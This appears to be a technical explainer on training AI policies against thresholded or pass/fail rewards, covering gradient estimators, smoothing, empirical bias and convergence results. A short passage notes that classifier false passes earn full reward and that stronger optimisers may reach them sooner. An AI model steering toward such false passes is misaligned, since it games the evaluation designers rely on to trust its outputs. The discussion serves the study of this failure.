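# Training AI systems against discontinuous or thresholded evaluation functions

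## What a thresholded evaluation is and how training uses it

A *thresholded evaluation* turns a measurement into a yes or a no by applying a fixed cut-off. For example, a program may pass only if it succeeds on enough unit tests, and a safety classifier may block a reply if its probability of harm is too high. AI systems that learn by trial and error are very often scored with yes-or-no verdicts, which usually come from evaluations of this kind. As an output improves, the verdict stays the same for a long stretch and then changes all at once, which is a problem for training methods that work by many small improvements.

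### Policies, rewards and one step of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F. The current temperature is the *state*, and turning the heater on or off is the *action*. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The *reward* is a number that rates the outcome, here 1 if the temperature is within 2° of the target and 0 otherwise. At the start, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes, the actions that led to more reward become more probable, and the thermostat settles on a sensible policy.

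For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a complete response, which usually receives a single reward. The policy is the neural network, and its parameters, θ, are the numbers that training can change.

Because the policy picks its actions at random, a single attempt is weak evidence of how good it is. Training therefore tries to raise the *expected reward*, J(θ), which is the average reward over everything the policy might produce, weighted by probability. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer, as Li and Ng (2025) point out in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. A model that solves a problem on three attempts in ten has an expected reward of 0.3 on that problem.

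*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) splits a training step into a simulation phase and an optimisation phase. In the simulation phase, the current policy produces a batch of actions, the evaluation scores each one, and the scores go into an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which a small change of θ raises J(θ) fastest. In the optimisation phase, the optimiser moves θ a short way along that estimate. The loop then repeats with the updated policy. When training starts from an already capable language model, developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting too far from that model. The penalty varies smoothly with θ, so any jumps come from the reward.

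### The cut-off and its four forms

Write s for the *underlying score* and h for the cut-off. In its plainest form a thresholded evaluation is

r = 1[s ≥ h],

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The outputs with s ≥ h make up the *pass region*. The reward is constant inside this region and constant outside it, and each such flat stretch is a *plateau*. Lambert's thermostat fits the formula if s is minus the distance from 70°F and h is −2. A room at 67°F and a room at 40°F both earn 0, so the reward carries no trace of the fact that one of them nearly made it.

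The most common form of thresholded evaluation is the pass/fail verdict. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety classifier that takes a piece of content and a yes/no question about it, such as whether it promotes violence. The classifier produces log-probabilities for "yes" and "no", a softmax converts them into a single score between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.5 determines the verdict. When "yes" means the content is harmful, content passes if its score is below the threshold. A score of 0.49 gets the same verdict as 0.01 and the opposite verdict from 0.51.

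Developers don't have to apply a threshold to a score before using it as a reward. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses a guard model's probability of "safe" directly as the safety reward. This is a *graded reward*, which ranks two answers even when both would pass. *ThinkSafe* also uses a pass/fail format reward, which is 1 if the response's reasoning sits inside exactly one correctly ordered pair of markers and 0 otherwise, so one training run can contain both kinds. Some tests have only two possible results, so there is no finer score to use. Li and Ng, for example, give 1 when the final answer fully matches the reference and 0 when it does not.

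A gate, by contrast, switches another reward off. *SafeCtrl-RL* (Orme, Yu and Tan, 2026) trains a small agent to choose among eleven ways of adjusting a chatbot's instructions, while the chatbot itself stays fixed. The base reward multiplies a quality score, raised to the sixth power, by a safety score, raised to the fourth. If the lowest of several critical safety scores is under a threshold, the reward becomes zero whatever the quality. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, a response with quality 0.95 and overall safety 0.9 earns about 0.48 if its lowest critical score is 0.80, and nothing if that score is 0.79. The reward is graded above the threshold and flat below it, and the size of the drop depends on the response's quality and overall safety. The gate is meant to stop the agent from sacrificing safety for quality.

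Gates can also test a model's plan or the structure of its output. In *AUDITPLAN* (2026), a safe answer earns a large reward only if the model has first written a correct plan, and a safe answer with the wrong plan earns a penalty. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies 0/1 checks on the structure of an output, so one failed check makes the product zero.

CartPole, a textbook control task, has a penalty that begins at a limit. A cart slides along a track with a pole balanced on top. In Lambert's version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every time step in which the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre and the pole within 12° of upright, and the episode ends when either limit is exceeded. A pole tilted 11.9° still earns the full reward, but at 12.1° the agent loses all the reward it could still have collected. Some penalties begin at a limit without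 such a jump. Mohamed and colleagues discuss a financial option that pays max(price − K, 0), which is nothing up to the level K and then one unit more for each unit of price. A penalty of the same shape bends at the limit, and its slope beyond that point still shows which direction leads back to the limit.

Rounding into steps uses more than one cut-off. Besides the answer reward, Li and Ng score each sentence of a model's reasoning against reference passages, giving 1 if the passages entail the sentence, 0 if they are neutral and −1 if they contradict it. This scale reduces degrees of support to three levels. Li and Ng then average the sentence scores, so the score for a ten-sentence response changes in steps of 0.1. With enough steps, the distinction between a rounded reward and a graded one matters little in practice.

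All four forms repeat the errors of the score they are based on. *SafeRI* (2026) tests a classifier that flags an answer when its highest probability of being unsafe reaches 0.8. On pairs of safe and unsafe beginnings of answers to the same prompts, the classifier had a recall of 0.920, so 8 in 100 unsafe beginnings stayed under the threshold. Each of those is a *false pass*, an output that the evaluation accepts but the designers did not want. The precision was 0.885, so about 11 or 12 in 100 flagged beginnings were safe. In training, a reward based on such a classifier would reinforce the unsafe outputs it missed and penalize the safe ones it flagged.

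### Where the jump is, and where it is not

Gradient training can work with a pass/fail reward, even though the reward for each *action* is a step function with no useful slope, because the expected reward does not jump as the model's *parameters* change in most training. Suppose a small update raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.31. Each answer still earns 0 or 1, but the expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.31, and half the update would have raised it by about half as much.

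The smallest case with a continuous action has a single parameter. An agent draws an action a from a normal distribution with mean θ and spread σ (its standard deviation), and the reward is 1 if a ≥ h and 0 otherwise. Here the action serves as its own underlying score. Training can change θ, while σ and h are fixed. To find the expected reward, write the action as a = θ + σε, where ε is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The action passes when ε ≥ (h − θ)/σ. The normal curve is symmetric, so the probability of that event is

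J(θ) = Φ((θ − h)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is at most z. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, use the same example with the cut-off at zero. The reward is a cliff. The expected reward is a smooth S-shaped curve that rises everywhere, with no corner even at θ = h.

Smooth does not mean steep. With σ = 1, the formula gives these values:

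| Distance of θ below the cut-off | Expected reward | Slope of the curve | Average draws per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.00013 | about 32,000 |

At distance 4 the curve slopes in the right direction, but a batch of 1,000 draws contains no passes about 97 times in 100. A batch of zeros looks the same whether the cut-off is near, far away or in the opposite direction. The expected reward no longer has a discontinuity, but it still has a plateau where the curve is almost flat.

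Averaging a function over random perturbations of its input, as the agent's own randomness does here, is called *smoothing*. *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies* (2018) uses it for training by replacing the value of an action with the average value of actions drawn around it. A larger spread σ gives more smoothing. Doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the expected reward from 0.00003 to 0.023 when the mean is 4 below the cut-off h. But when the mean is 2 above h, it lowers the expected reward from 0.977 to 0.841, because more of the draws fall below h.

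If σ instead shrinks towards zero, the S-curve approaches the original step. The expected reward of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, can jump as the parameters change. A language model that always picks its most probable next token is such a policy. A tiny change in θ usually leaves its answer the same, but it sometimes changes a token choice, which may change the verdict.

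### Three routes to a better policy

The *score-function estimator*, also called REINFORCE, leaves the reward as it is and differentiates the policy's probabilities. It rests on the identity

∇J(θ) = E[r(a) ∇ log p(a; θ)],

in which p(a; θ) is the probability (or density) of the action and E is the average over actions drawn from the policy. The optimiser draws actions, multiplies each reward by the gradient of that action's log-probability, and averages; actions that earned reward become more probable. In the normal example a pass contributes ε/σ and a failure contributes nothing. At distance 2, one draw in 44 passes, with an average ε of about 2.4, and 2.4 divided by 44 is the slope of 0.054 in the table. The reward itself needs no slope anywhere. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) puts it formally: the estimator imposes no continuity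 or differentiability requirement on the objective. It also covers discrete actions such as words, as *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) restates, at the cost of estimates that can be very noisy. GRPO, a common method for language models, belongs to this family and rewards each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

The *pathwise estimator* differentiates the reward itself. It fixes the random draw ε, treats the action a = θ + σε as a function of θ, and computes how the reward of that action would change if θ moved slightly. *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators* (Levy and Ermon, 2018) compares the two estimators. The pathwise one generally has less noise, but it needs a reward that is differentiable along the path from parameter to action, so its basic form can't handle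 discrete actions. Engineers favour it where a physics simulator can supply exact derivatives. It fails on a step reward because a slight change in θ leaves almost every draw on the same side of the cut-off. The derivative is therefore zero for almost every draw, even at θ = h, where the true slope is 0.40. The usual remedy is a *surrogate*, a smooth function that replaces the threshold during training.

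A *derivative-free method* needs only the values of the objective, or in some versions only comparisons between them. The main example is evolution strategies, which *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models with billions of parameters. The method makes a population of copies of the model (30 was enough in the paper's experiments), adds different random noise to the parameters of each, lets every copy answer, and records its reward. It then rescales the rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and moves the original parameters towards the noise that scored above average and away from the noise that scored below. Each copy always picks its most probable token, so the only randomness is in the parameters. The reward of such a policy jumps as θ changes, but the method still works because it averages over the population. *Evolution Strategies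 at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument: if the distribution of copies varies smoothly with its centre, then so does their average reward, even when the reward of a single copy is discontinuous. The gradient estimate has the same form as the score-function identity, with perturbed parameters in place of actions. The method improves the average reward of the population, which can differ from the reward of the model at its centre. The approach is in current use, and *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses a variant for language-model training that needs less computation.

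### Three separate questions

Whether the optimiser can find an improving direction depends on the route, the starting point and the number of samples. It does not depend on whether passing the evaluation is a good goal. For the normal example with σ = 1 and the score-function estimator, a few hundred draws at distance 2 will contain several passes, enough for a usable estimate. At distance 4, they will almost certainly contain none.

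The thresholded objective gives an action of h + 0.01 the same reward as an action of h + 10. J(θ) still rises as θ increases past h, because fewer sampled actions fall below h. If the pass region contains false passes, they also receive full reward, and a better optimiser may reach them sooner.

When θ is two units above the cut-off h, the expected reward is 0.977, but about one action in 44 still falls below h. That may be tolerable if h is the pass mark of a test. If h is a limit that no action may cross, a high average reward does not guarantee that the agent never crosses it.

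## Theory: estimating a gradient across a jump

A gradient estimate comes from a finite batch of random draws, so its error varies from batch to batch. The estimate is *unbiased* if its average over all possible batches equals the true gradient. On a step-shaped reward, the score-function estimator is unbiased and the pathwise estimator is not. Their derivations apply the derivative to different functions.

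### The score-function estimator differentiates the policy

Write the expected reward as an integral over actions:

J(θ) = ∫ r(a) p(a; θ) da.

The parameter θ appears only in the density p. The reward r(a) of a given action is a fixed number, whatever θ is, so the derivative acts on p alone:

∇J(θ) = ∫ r(a) ∇p(a; θ) da.

Since ∇p = p ∇log p, this is the same as

∇J(θ) = ∫ r(a) p(a; θ) ∇log p(a; θ) da = E[r(a) ∇log p(a; θ)].

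This is the score-function identity. The derivation needs a density that varies smoothly with θ and a reward that does not grow too fast. It does not use the slope of r, so r may jump. For discrete actions, a sum replaces the integral. In a task with many steps, the environment's transition probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out of ∇log p, so the environment's dynamics may jump as well.

In the running example, log p(a; θ) is −(a − θ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and its derivative with respect to θ is (a − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. Let d = h − θ be how far the mean is below the cut-off, and let φ be the standard normal density. An action passes when ε ≥ d/σ. Averaging over all actions, with ε/σ for each pass and zero for each failure, gives φ(d/σ)/σ, which is the slope of the S-curve Φ((θ − h)/σ).

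Suh and colleagues state the general result as a lemma about control tasks with many time steps. They assume Gaussian noise with σ > 0 on every action, a starting state with finite moments, a policy that is continuously differentiable everywhere, and dynamics and costs that grow no faster than a polynomial. Under these conditions, the score-function estimator is unbiased even if the costs and dynamics are discontinuous.

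### The pathwise estimator returns zero

The pathwise derivation starts from the same J(θ) but writes the action as θ + σε:

J(θ) = E[r(θ + σε)].

Because θ is now inside the reward, the estimator moves the derivative inside the average and uses E[∇r(θ + σε)] as the gradient. If r is a step function with its jump at h, ∇r is zero unless the action lands exactly on h, which has probability zero. The average and the measured variance are therefore both 0, regardless of batch size.

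When d = 2, raising θ by 0.01 moves about one draw in 1,800 from fail to pass. For that draw the reward rises by 1, a rate of 100 per unit of θ. Averaged over all draws, the rate is close to the true slope of 0.054. Raising θ by only 0.001 moves about a tenth as many draws, each at ten times the rate, so the average barely changes. In the limit, the whole gradient comes from an event of probability zero. Physicists write the slope of a step as a Dirac delta, an infinitely thin spike with an integral of 1. This gives the right gradient when the integral is solved analytically, but Suh and colleagues point out that it is incompatible with averaging over samples, because no sample lands on the spike.

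Their lemma for the pathwise estimator therefore adds two conditions to the earlier ones. The costs must be continuously differentiable, and the dynamics must be locally Lipschitz, which means that within any small region the output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. These conditions are sufficient but slightly stricter than necessary. A penalty that bends at the limit without jumping, such as max(a − h, 0), is not differentiable there, but the pathwise estimator still handles it correctly. Its samples are 1 when a is above h and 0 when a is below h, and their average, Φ((θ − h)/σ), is the true slope of the expected penalty.

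An optimiser that uses pathwise estimates doesn't always stand still on a thresholded reward. It may move to the wrong place. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (2023) gives an example with the objective

−0.5θ² + 1[s + θ ≥ 0],

where s is a standard normal draw. This is the running example with σ = 1 and h = 0, plus a smooth penalty for moving θ away from zero. The pathwise estimate is −θ for every draw, which is the slope of the penalty with nothing from the reward. An optimiser that follows it settles at θ = 0, where the expected objective is 0.5. The true gradient there is still 0.399, and the maximum lies at about θ = 0.37, where the objective is 0.576.

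Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, recover the missing part of the gradient by splitting the space of random draws into regions where the function is smooth and boundaries where it may not be. They use the ordinary pathwise estimate inside each region and a separate sampling procedure along each boundary, and the sum is unbiased. In the running example, the regions contribute nothing, so the entire gradient comes from the boundary. It equals the height of the jump times the density of actions at the cut-off, 1 × φ(d/σ)/σ. The method requires knowing where the boundary is, which is easy for a formula with an explicit if-condition but much harder for a suite of unit tests or a safety classifier.

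### Unbiased estimates can still be useless

The score-function estimator is unbiased at every distance from the cut-off, but the number of draws it needs varies enormously. With σ = 1:

| Distance below the cut-off | True gradient | Chance that 50 draws contain no pass | Draws for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | practically 0 | about 210 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 32% | about 4,400 |
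| 4 | 0.00013 | 99.8% | about 3.2 million |

At distance 4, a batch of 50 rarely contains a pass. When it does, ε for that pass is typically around 4.2, and the batch gives an estimate of about 0.085, more than 600 times the true gradient. The average over all batches is correct, but no individual batch is close to it. Many optimisers rescale their steps by the size of recent gradients, which can compensate for a small gradient but not for the high ratio of noise to signal, because rescaling changes both equally.

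Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the score-function estimate. If the total cost never exceeds B in size, and the policy's action changes by at most C per unit of θ, the variance over N samples is at most

B²C²Hn/(Nσ²),

where H is the number of time steps and n is the number of action dimensions. The slope of the reward does not appear in the bound, so a steeper cliff does not make it worse. But the bound grows with the length of the task, so 200 steps allow 200 times the variance of one. It is also a bound on absolute error. In the running example it equals 1/N at every distance, while the gradient itself shrinks by a factor of 3,000 between distance 0 and distance 4.

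Subtracting a baseline b from the reward can lower the variance and keeps the estimate unbiased, because b times the average of ε is zero. Suh and colleagues set b to the reward from an attempt without noise. When θ is 2 above the cut-off, that attempt passes, so b = 1 and only the rare failures contribute, which reduces the variance of a single draw from 0.87 to 0.13. When θ is below the cut-off, the noiseless attempt fails, so b = 0 and the baseline doesn't help a policy stuck on the lower plateau.

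### Steep surrogates and empirical bias

A designer who wants to keep the pathwise estimator can replace the step with a smooth surrogate. Levy and Ermon use a sigmoid of the underlying score. In the notation of the running example,

r_k(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−k(a − h))),

where k sets the steepness. In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the reward of 1 for reaching position 0.5 becomes a sigmoid centred on 0.5. As k grows, the surrogate approaches the step everywhere except at the cut-off itself, where it stays at one half.

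Levy and Ermon also prove that a pass/fail reward has a sequence of smooth surrogates whose optimal policies approach the original optimum in value. In principle, then, optimising a close enough surrogate is as good as optimising the pass/fail reward itself. However, the proof does not show whether training finds these optimal policies or how noisy the gradients become in the process.

A shallow sigmoid provides a useful signal from nearly every draw, including failures, which no estimator based on verdicts can do. At an action 4 below the cut-off, the slope is 0.018 with k = 1, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ with k = 10, which is too small to be useful. The signal comes from the underlying score, which is lost in the verdict, so the designer must be able to compute and differentiate that score. Some tests have no underlying score.

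Making the surrogate steeper brings it closer to the real objective but creates what Suh and colleagues call *empirical bias*. An estimate has empirical bias if it is unbiased in theory but almost always looks like a precise estimate of the wrong value. Their definition has three numbers. A random estimate z has (β, Δ, S)-empirical bias if there is an event of probability at least 1 − β such that, when it happens,

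- the average of z is at least Δ away from its true mean, and
- z stays within S of that misleading average.

If β and S are small, almost every sample is wrong by about Δ and the samples agree with one another.

Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a model of friction that replaces the jump with a straight ramp. In the running example, the equivalent is a reward that rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a width ν centred on h. The pathwise sample is then 1/ν if the action lands on the ramp and 0 if it misses. With d = 2, σ = 1 and ν = 0.01, an action lands on the ramp with probability 0.00054 and then gives a sample of 100, so the mean is 0.054, the correct value. But 97% of batches of 50 miss the ramp and return zero with zero measured variance. A batch with one hit returns 2, which is 37 times the correct value. In the definition's terms, β = 0.00054, Δ = 0.054 and S = 0.

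The true variance is large even though the measured variance is usually zero. The general bound is

Var[z] ≥ Δ₀²/β, with Δ₀ = max{0, (1 − β)Δ − β‖E[z]‖}.

For the ramp this gives 5.39, and the actual variance is 5.40. The table compares estimators at distance 2:

| Estimator | Average estimate | Variance of one draw | Batches of 50 that are all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-function, real step | 0.054 | 0.13 | 32% |
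| Pathwise, ramp of width 1 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 4% |
| Pathwise, ramp of width 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.54 | 76% |
| Pathwise, ramp of width 0.01 | 0.054 | 5.4 | 97% |
| Pathwise, real step | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The wide ramp gives a less noisy gradient estimate than the score-function estimator, but the gradient is 12% too large, and actions that miss the cut-off by less than 0.5 get partial credit. A ramp narrow enough to approximate the jump closely loses this advantage, because the variance grows like 1/ν as ν shrinks. At ν = 0 the variance drops to zero, but the estimator is biased.

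By this definition, the score-function estimator also has empirical bias on a distant plateau, since 99.8% of batches at distance 4 are all zeros. This bias shrinks as the policy approaches the cut-off, but the pathwise estimator on a steep ramp remains biased there. With a ramp of width 0.01, 82% of batches are still all zeros when θ is exactly at h.

In *Diagonalisation SGD*, Wagner, Khajwal and Ong (2024) start with a smooth approximation and sharpen it during optimisation, instead of choosing a single width. They prove that, with their sharpening schedule, the method converges to stationary points of the original objective.

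*Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) also discusses blending the two estimators. Giving more weight to the one with the lower measured variance fails on a step, because the pathwise estimate has a measured variance of zero and gets all the weight. Suh and colleagues therefore cap its weight using the gap between the two estimates. Suppose that at the cut-off the score-function estimate is 0.40, with a confidence bound of 0.05 on its error, and the designer tolerates a total error of 0.10. The pathwise estimate is 0, so the gap is 0.40, and its weight can be at most (0.10 − 0.05)/0.40, or 0.125. If the confidence bound alone exceeds the tolerance, the rule uses only the score-function estimate. That protects against a misleading pathwise estimate, but on a plateau far from the cut-off the score-function estimate is usually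 zero too.

### Straight-through gradients

A *straight-through gradient* keeps the hard threshold when computing the reward but uses a different derivative when computing the gradient. The simplest version treats the step as the identity function, which has a slope of 1 everywhere. Engineers use this method for networks with on/off units or rounding because it needs almost no extra code and always gives a signal.

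In the running example the straight-through estimate is 1 for every draw, whether the action passes or fails. This is the gradient of the average underlying score, E[a], so the optimiser is in effect maximising the score without the cut-off. The estimate has the right direction, because a higher score is always at least as good here, but the wrong size, which matters when the reward is traded off against another term. With the penalty −0.5θ² in the objective, the estimate becomes 1 − θ and the optimiser settles at θ = 1. The expected objective there is 0.34, compared with 0.576 at the true maximum and 0.5 for the pathwise estimator, which gets no gradient from the reward. Substituting the slope of a sigmoid centred on the cut-off would limit the reward gradient to actions near h, but a steep sigmoid again leaves most draws with almost no gradient.

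### Deterministic policies and the smoothed Bellman equation

*Deterministic policy gradient* methods train a deterministic policy π. They rely on the action value Q(s, a), the expected total reward after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, with later rewards discounted. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, start from the standard formula,

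∇J(θ) = E[∇π(s) · ∂Q(s, a)/∂a], evaluated at a = π(s).

This is the chain rule, with one factor for how θ changes the action and another for how the action changes the value. In a one-step task with a thresholded reward, Q is the reward, so its slope is zero on both sides of the cut-off and undefined at the cut-off. In longer tasks, randomness in the environment can smooth out later rewards, but a jump in the immediate reward remains in Q.

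In practice, a neural network called the critic stands in for Q, so a slope is always available. But training fits the critic's values, and accurate values don't guarantee accurate slopes. Suppose the true value is flat and the critic has a sinusoidal ripple with amplitude 0.01 and wavelength 0.1. The critic's values are accurate to within 0.01, but its slope swings between −0.63 and 0.63. Na and Lee illustrate the problem with a one-state task that rewards only actions close to 0.5, where the learned critic's slopes are irregular.

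Adding a little noise and shrinking it toward zero does not make the formula work on a step. For a differentiable Q, the gradient of a Gaussian policy approaches the deterministic gradient as σ goes to zero. On a step, the gradient term φ(d/σ)/σ goes to zero at any nonzero distance d from the cut-off and to infinity at the cut-off.

Na and Lee instead keep the noise and build it into the definition of the action value. The ordinary Bellman equation expresses the value of an action through the value of the next one:

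Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, π(s′))],

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ is below 1. For the smoothed version, they first define the value of a state as an average over noisy actions, with w a standard normal draw:

V_σ(s) = E[Q_σ(s, π(s) + σw)].

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, Q_σ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[V_σ(s′)]. Substituting the definition of V_σ gives the smoothed Bellman equation:

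Q_σ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Q_σ(s′, π(s′) + σw)].

The equation has only one solution, even if the reward R jumps. If two candidate functions differ by at most D anywhere, substituting both into the right-hand side and subtracting the results cancels R, whatever its shape. This leaves γ times an average of their differences, which is at most γD. Each repetition multiplies this bound by γ again, so both candidates converge to the same function.

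The resulting gradient,

∇J_σ(θ) = E[∇π(s) · (ã − π(s)) Q_σ(s, ã)/σ²],

averages over noisy actions ã = π(s) + σw and uses only the values of Q_σ, never its slope. This is less new than it looks. Na and Lee show in an appendix that Q_σ is the ordinary action value of a Gaussian policy, and that the formula is the ordinary score-function gradient for that policy. In a one-step task it reduces to rε/σ, the estimator from the start of this section. The practical gain is that the critic can evaluate many noisy actions for each recorded state without new trials in the environment. If the critic has never been trained on a passing action, though, those extra evaluations can't reveal where the pass region is.

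Na and Lee also bound the difference between the smoothed and original values by a multiple of σ, but the bound assumes a Lipschitz reward, which rules out a jump. No such bound holds in the running example. With θ exactly at h, the deterministic policy always passes and earns 1, but Gaussian noise of any size makes half of its actions fail and lowers the expected reward to 0.5.

### Exploration noise as heat

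Imagine a long metal rod at temperature 1 to the right of the point h and temperature 0 to the left. As heat spreads, the jump in temperature softens into an S-curve. After a time t, the temperature at point x is Φ((x − h)/√t), which is the expected reward of the running example with x = θ and t = σ². Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, prove this for Gaussian policies in general. With the state held fixed, the average action value u solves the heat equation, which in one dimension is

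2 ∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x².

In the analogy with the heat equation, the policy's mean corresponds to position, its variance to time, and the unsmoothed action value to the initial temperature.

Heat flow removes fine detail first. It multiplies the height of a ripple cos(kx) in the landscape by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.5, a ripple of wavelength 1 shrinks to 0.7% of its original height, while one of wavelength 10 stays at 95%. A jump contains ripples of every wavelength, and the noise removes the short ones that make it sharp.

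More noise also spreads the slope further from the cut-off. At distance 4, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the gradient about 200-fold, from 0.00013 to 0.027. It also lowers the chance that a batch of 50 contains no pass from 99.8% to 32%. The gradient peaks at 0.060 when σ equals the distance, then falls to 0.044 at σ = 8.

Too little noise leaves the objective rough, and thresholds are not the only cause of roughness. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) shows that the objective of a deterministic policy can lack a gradient even when every cost is continuous. This can happen when small differences in the state grow faster than discounting shrinks them. With a discount factor of 0.99, growth of just over 1% per step is enough. In one of the paper's examples, each step multiplies the state by a constant, with its size capped at 1, and the cost is the size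 of the state. If the constant is 1.1, the total discounted cost is 0 when the state starts at exactly 0, but about 26 out of a possible 100 when it starts one millionth away. Replacing a thresholded reward with a graded one would not smooth the objective in such a system.

Too much noise erases narrow optima. Suppose the reward is 1 inside an interval of width 0.1 and 0.2 across a broad region far away. With σ = 0.05, a policy centred on the interval averages 0.68, so the interval is the better target. With σ = 1, the same policy averages 0.04, and the smoothed objective is highest in the broad region. Wang and colleagues attribute policy-gradient failures at balancing a simulated quadrotor to such a narrow optimum. They link the trade-off to the uncertainty principle of harmonic analysis. Noise narrow enough to keep the features of the reward landscape in place also preserves its high-frequency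 variation.

A natural compromise is to start with a lot of noise and reduce it during training. In the heat picture this means running time backwards, and the backward heat equation is *ill-posed*. Any smoothed landscape has others arbitrarily close to it that no starting landscape could have produced. Undoing the smoothing at σ = 0.5 would multiply a ripple of wavelength 1 in the smoothed landscape by about 140, so an error of 0.01 would become 1.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small perturbation can change where training ends up as the noise shrinks. This is less of a problem for an optimiser, because it draws new samples at each noise level and never has to reconstruct the sharp landscape from the blurred one. The path is also harmless with a single cut-off, since the gradient points towards the pass region at every σ. The danger is greater with several pass regions, because the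 noise level early in training can determine which one the policy approaches.

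## Theory: when search over a discontinuous objective converges

Smoothing gives a thresholded objective a gradient at every point, but this doesn't determine where an optimiser will end up after many steps. A *convergence guarantee* is a theorem about the whole sequence θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … that an optimiser produces. It usually states that the gradient tends to zero as the number of steps goes to infinity. A point with zero gradient may be the best point overall, the best in its neighbourhood, or only part of a flat region.

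### The bounded-slope assumption

Optimisation papers usually describe minimising a loss, which here is 1 minus the reward, so it is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. In a typical convergence proof, a step of size β lowers the loss by about β times the squared gradient, minus an error that depends on how fast the gradient changes along the step. The loss can't fall below zero, so if the errors stay small, the total decrease is finite and the gradient must approach zero.

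To control the errors, most proofs assume that the objective f is Lipschitz:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for some fixed L.

A jump violates the Lipschitz condition for every L. Between h − 0.001 and h the loss changes by 1, which is 1,000 times the distance, and closer pairs of points across the jump give larger ratios. Smoothing helps only while the noise scale σ is held fixed. A smoothed step has a slope of up to 0.40/σ, and this slope changes at a rate of up to 0.24/σ², so both grow without limit as σ shrinks. If f is Lipschitz, by contrast, the slope of its smoothed version never exceeds L, however small σ is.

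Recent results on derivative-free methods, also called *zeroth-order* methods, still assume that the objective is Lipschitz continuous. Paul and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization via Gaussian Smoothing*, prove that their method converges with probability 1 to the neighbourhood of generalised stationary points, even if the objective has corners. Their proof first shows that the gradient of the smoothed function equals the average of the original gradients, which requires the Lipschitz bound. The two differ for a step function, which is why the pathwise estimator fails there.

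*Subdifferentially Polynomially Bounded Functions and Gaussian Smoothing-Based Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Lei, Pong and colleagues, 2024) lets the slope grow like a polynomial far from the origin, which admits functions such as x². The slope must still be bounded within each small region, so the function cannot jump. *A Gaussian smoothing-based zeroth-order method for Goldstein second-order stationarity* (Lei, Pong and colleagues, 2026) also gives guarantees about curvature, but these require the gradient to be Lipschitz.

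### Averaged functions

Gupal and Norkin (1977) minimised a discontinuous function by following gradients of smoothed versions of it, gradually reducing the smoothing. They smoothed the function by averaging it over a small box around each point, then averaging the result in the same way. For a step function, the first average gives a straight ramp with two corners, and the second rounds off the corners so that a gradient exists everywhere.

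Ermoliev, Norkin and Wets (1995), in *The Minimization of Discontinuous Functions*, worked out when this approximation is sound. Their motivating examples include control systems that behave differently before and after an accident. They show that the averaged functions *epi-converge* to the original as the region averaged over shrinks, so if near-minimisers of the averaged functions approach some point, that point minimises the original.

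The result requires a condition called strong lower semicontinuity. At a jump, the function must take the lower of the two values, and it must be possible to approach that value through points where the function is continuous. The loss in the running example qualifies because an action exactly at h passes, as do all actions just above it. A test that accepts only one real number does not qualify. Averaging gives no weight to a single point, so the smoothed loss would be 1 everywhere.

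Epi-convergence concerns minimisers, though, and an optimiser that follows gradients only finds places where the gradient is small.

### How fast the noise may shrink

Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes*, give conditions under which the gradients do tend to zero. They study the recursion

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − βₙ ∇Lₙ(θₙ), with βₙ = c₁n^(−ι) and γₙ = c₂n^(−κ).

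Here βₙ is the step size, and Lₙ is the loss smoothed with Gaussian noise of variance γₙ, so σ = √γₙ. The exponents ι and κ set how fast the steps and the noise shrink. The evaluation may be random, for example because each step uses a different batch of test questions. The optimiser then follows the smoothed gradient for the current batch.

A number α between 0 and 1 describes how rough the loss is. Nearby points at distance δ may differ in loss by a multiple of δ^α. With α = 1 this is a Lipschitz condition. With α = 0 the allowance is a constant at any distance, so the loss may have bounded jumps. For that case and a pass/fail loss, the conditions are:

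| Evaluation | Gradient returns arbitrarily close to zero | Gradient tends to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | κ < ι | 1.5κ < ι |
| Noisy | 2κ < ι | 2κ < ι |

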